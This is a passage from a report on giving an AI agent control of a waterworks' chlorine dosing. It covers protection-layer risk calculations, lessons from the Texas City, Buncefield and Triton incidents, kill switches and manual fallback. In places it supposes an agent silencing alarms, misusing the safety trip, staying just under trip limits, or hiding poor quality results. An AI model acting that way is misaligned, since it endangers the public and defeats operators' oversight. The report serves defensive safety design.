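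An agent at Texas City would have seen the same false level reading. It might still have noticed the problem by comparing flows. At 10.10 am, the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and only about 4,100 leaving, and the actual outflow was even lower. This is a good argument for letting an agent warn operators. A working high-level trip would have shut off the feed without anyone having to interpret the readings. The CSB recommends independent safety instrumented systems for towers where overfilling could be severe.

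### Triton, 2017

The safeguards at Buncefield and Texas City failed through poor design and neglect. In 2017, attackers targeted a safety system at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. They moved from the business network through the control network to the safety controllers, where they installed malware called Triton.

Triton gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The malware also contained bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation of the shutdown uncovered the malware. The plant benefited partly from luck and partly from controllers that shut the process down when they detected a fault.

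The safety controllers were separate devices, but the attackers could reach them over a network. The FBI recommends isolating safety networks, using one-way gateways for any data that leaves them, and locking controllers in cabinets. It also recommends an alarm whenever someone turns a controller's key switch to the programming position. At the waterworks, a one-way gateway could send the trip's chlorine reading to the agent without letting the agent send anything back.

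John Strand, owner of a security company, argues in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that operators cannot isolate some old systems without causing serious operational problems. A plant that cannot separate its safety system from its control network has a strong reason to keep its agent read-only.

### How often an overdose gets past the safeguards

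Engineers can use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate how well several safeguards work together. They multiply the number of times a year that something goes wrong by each protection layer's probability of failing to stop it.

| At the waterworks | Assumed figure |
|---|---|
| Control failures that would cause a chlorine overdose | 0.1 a year |
| The high-chlorine alarm does not lead to a correct response | 1 in 10 |
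| The trip fails to stop the pump | 1 in 100 |

The expected rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overdoses a year

or one in 10,000 years. The first two figures are in line with British practice. Under the fuel-storage guidance, a plant cannot claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, which is about 0.09 a year, even if its records look better. HSE gives 1 in 10 as the typical probability that an operator fails to respond correctly in a well-designed system.

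The alarm counts as a protection layer only if it has its own sensor. If it uses the dosing analyser, one false low reading could both cause the overdose and keep the alarm silent.

Now suppose managers let the agent manage the alarms. The agent could cause an overdose and also silence the warning, so engineers have to leave the alarm out of the calculation:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 overdoses a year

The expected rate is ten times as high, although nobody has changed the pump or the trip. This is an extreme case of the shared failures that weaken a pair of similar agents. If the agent could disable the trip as well, the rate would be 0.1 a year, or one overdose a decade.

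The assumed 0.1 control failures a year may also be too low for a plant with an agent. If an agent makes 8,760 dosing decisions a year, its errors alone would exceed that rate if more than one decision in 87,600 were dangerous. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 263,000 simulated decisions without a dangerous one to show with 95 percent confidence that the agent stays below that rate.

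The PLC's range limit could keep some of the agent's dangerous decisions from taking effect. But the fuel-storage guidance counts operators as part of the control system when normal control depends on them, and the same reasoning would include the agent. In the simplest form of the analysis, engineers then give the limit no credit. In a more detailed analysis, they can credit it with stopping up to nine in ten bad setpoints if they show that it is sufficiently independent of the agent.

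### When the agent causes frequent demands

Each event that requires a safeguard to act is called a demand. The simple multiplication assumes that demands are rare, and HSE treats a safety system as low-demand only if it has to act no more than once a year. Above that rate, engineers use the safety system's failure rate instead of its probability of failing on demand.

Suppose an update accidentally removes the range limit from the PLC, and the agent's bad setpoints trigger the trip ten times a year. With no effective alarm, the simple formula gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 overdoses a year. This estimate is too high, because an overdose can happen only if the trip has already failed.

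The trip's failure rate follows from its test schedule. If it fails at a constant rate λ and staff test it every T years, it has been broken for half the test interval on average when they discover the fault. The probability that it is broken at a random moment is therefore about

λT / 2

For a yearly test and a probability of 0.01, λ is 0.02 a year, or one failure in 50 years. With ten demands a year, the next demand usually arrives within weeks of a failure, long before the next test. Almost every failure of the trip then leads to an overdose, so the overdose rate approaches 0.02 a year.

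If demands arrive at random at a rate of D a year and staff test the trip yearly, a closer estimate is

λ × [1 − (1 − e^−D) / D]

which multiplies the trip's failure rate by the chance that a demand arrives before the next test.

| Demands on the trip per year | Simple formula | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.020 |

An overdose is now almost 200 times as likely as in the original calculation, even though the agent has not broken the trip. Testing the trip monthly would help less than expected from the simple formula. Monthly tests would cut the overdose rate to about a twelfth with one demand every ten years, but only to about a third, from 0.018 to 0.006, with ten demands a year.

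Reducing the number of demands is more effective. The waterworks can suspend the agent's write access whenever the trip operates and restore it only after someone has found the cause. HSE recommends that protective systems indicate when they have acted, so staff should know when the trip has operated. Otherwise, if access is not suspended, an agent might come to use the trip as an ordinary way of stopping the pump. The supervisors at Buncefield relied on their alarms in much this way to control the filling of tanks.

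### Why deliberate demands are different

Random faults occur whether or not the trip is working, but an attacker who controls the agent could wait until staff switch the trip off for maintenance. The attacker could also wait until the trip is on but more likely to be broken. With yearly tests, the probability that it is broken rises from almost zero after one test to about 2 percent just before the next. An attacker who knows the test date could therefore act just before it, when the risk is double the 1 percent average.

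An attacker who reaches the safety system first, as with Triton, can ensure that it fails. The trip's 0.01 probability of failure doesn't apply then, because it covers only accidental faults. Engineers should use the calculation for those faults and ask separately whether anyone could disable the trip before causing the overdose.

An attacker who does not know whether the high-chlorine trip works has to test it, and each failed attempt stops the pump and alerts staff. Suspending the agent after the first attempt makes a second one much harder. But an agent can avoid the trip altogether by keeping the chlorine just below the limit, at 3.4 mg/L, for a week.

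### What safety systems miss

A high-chlorine trip does not protect against underdosing, and it causes underdosing when it stops the dosing pump. The contact tank holds 30 minutes of water at the normal flow, so water without chlorine could start leaving the plant half an hour after the trip. The waterworks therefore also needs a low-chlorine trip that closes the outlet to the town. If a reservoir holds 4,000 cubic metres of treated water, then at the normal rate of use staff have about eight hours to restore dosing.

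Many machines are safe when stopped, but safety sometimes requires continued action. HSE gives emergency cooling as an example and warns that such systems depend heavily on power and other utilities. Disinfection must also keep running and has the same dependence, so a safety system that can only switch things off is not enough.

Safety systems may also allow **slow equipment damage**. Suppose an agent at another plant stops and restarts a large pump every five minutes to save energy. Those 288 starts a day could wear out the motor even if temperature and pressure always stay within their limits. Engineers can limit the number of starts, but only if they anticipate the problem.

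A plant can also make bad product while staying within every safety limit. A distillation column may run at a safe temperature and pressure but produce a batch that customers cannot use. The water at 3.4 mg/L might taste unpleasant without triggering the trip. Plants normally catch these problems with quality checks, which must be as independent of the agent as the safety systems are if the agent has a reason to hide a poor result.

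Failures that spread across a power grid are the hardest to stop at a single site. Suppose copies of the same agent control 40 battery sites, and one misleading price forecast causes every copy to cut its site's output by 5 megawatts. The grid loses 200 megawatts at once, although every site is operating within its own limits. If the grid's frequency then falls, each site's protection may disconnect the site to save its equipment, which makes the shortage worse.

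CISA and its partners warn that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure by linking actions more closely. A grid operator would need limits on the combined change from all 40 sites, since no site's safety system measures it. Owners could also stagger updates and decisions, but staggering decisions would not help for long if every copy of the agent kept acting on the same false forecast.

### Switching the agent off

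The waterworks needs an off switch that works without the agent's cooperation. A physical switch beside the PLC could make the PLC reject every setpoint from the agent's account. Any operator should be able to use the switch without asking permission.

Staff also have to test the safety system. At Buncefield, the control room screen had a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors did not know this. The waterworks could switch the agent off during a normal shift, send a harmless setpoint of 2.1 mg/L from the agent's account, and check that the PLC rejects it.

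The plant then needs a default dose. The last confirmed setpoint may be too low when the river is muddy, so a simple program could instead add the normal margin of 0.4 mg/L to an independent estimate of the loss. If that estimate is missing or out of date, the program could call an operator.

CISA advises operators to add failures of the AI to their existing safety and incident procedures. At the waterworks, the procedure could depend on what still works:

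| What staff cannot use | How the plant continues | What staff need |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The simple program sets the dose | An independent estimate of chlorine loss |
| The agent and the supervisory server | Staff enter the dose at the PLC | Someone on site |
| The agent, the server and the PLC | Staff set the pump speed by hand | Frequent hand samples and practice |
| The dosing pump | Staff close the outlet and use stored water | Enough water in the reservoir |

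Most failures of the agent should require only the first row. After an attack, however, staff may not know whether the server or the PLC is safe to use. They may have to operate by hand until engineers have checked and restored both, which could take days.

### Running the plant by hand

In a SANS Institute survey, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd reports the figure from the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report that calls for more attention to keeping infrastructure running during disruption.

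The figure is more relevant to an attack that also affects the controllers than to the loss of an agent alone, because conventional automation would usually still work without the agent. Some of the 85 percent could probably keep part of their operations going after two days, so the figure does not mean that all of them would have to shut down.

For the waterworks, 48 hours of manual dosing means six eight-hour shifts. If staff sample every half hour, they take 96 samples and may have to adjust the pump after each one. One person per shift may be able to do this at one plant. But if an operator normally supervises six waterworks remotely and the same attack affects them all, the utility needs someone at each site on every shift, or 36 shifts.

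Working without the agent one day a week keeps operators used to choosing a dose, but they also need to practise setting the pump speed without the PLC. They can do this safely while the plant's outlet is closed and the town is using stored water.

Managers should run a longer exercise, with the usual number of staff and no help from the vendor, before giving the agent write access. If the operators cannot keep the chlorine within limits for 48 hours, the plant needs more staff, training or stored water before it depends on the agent.
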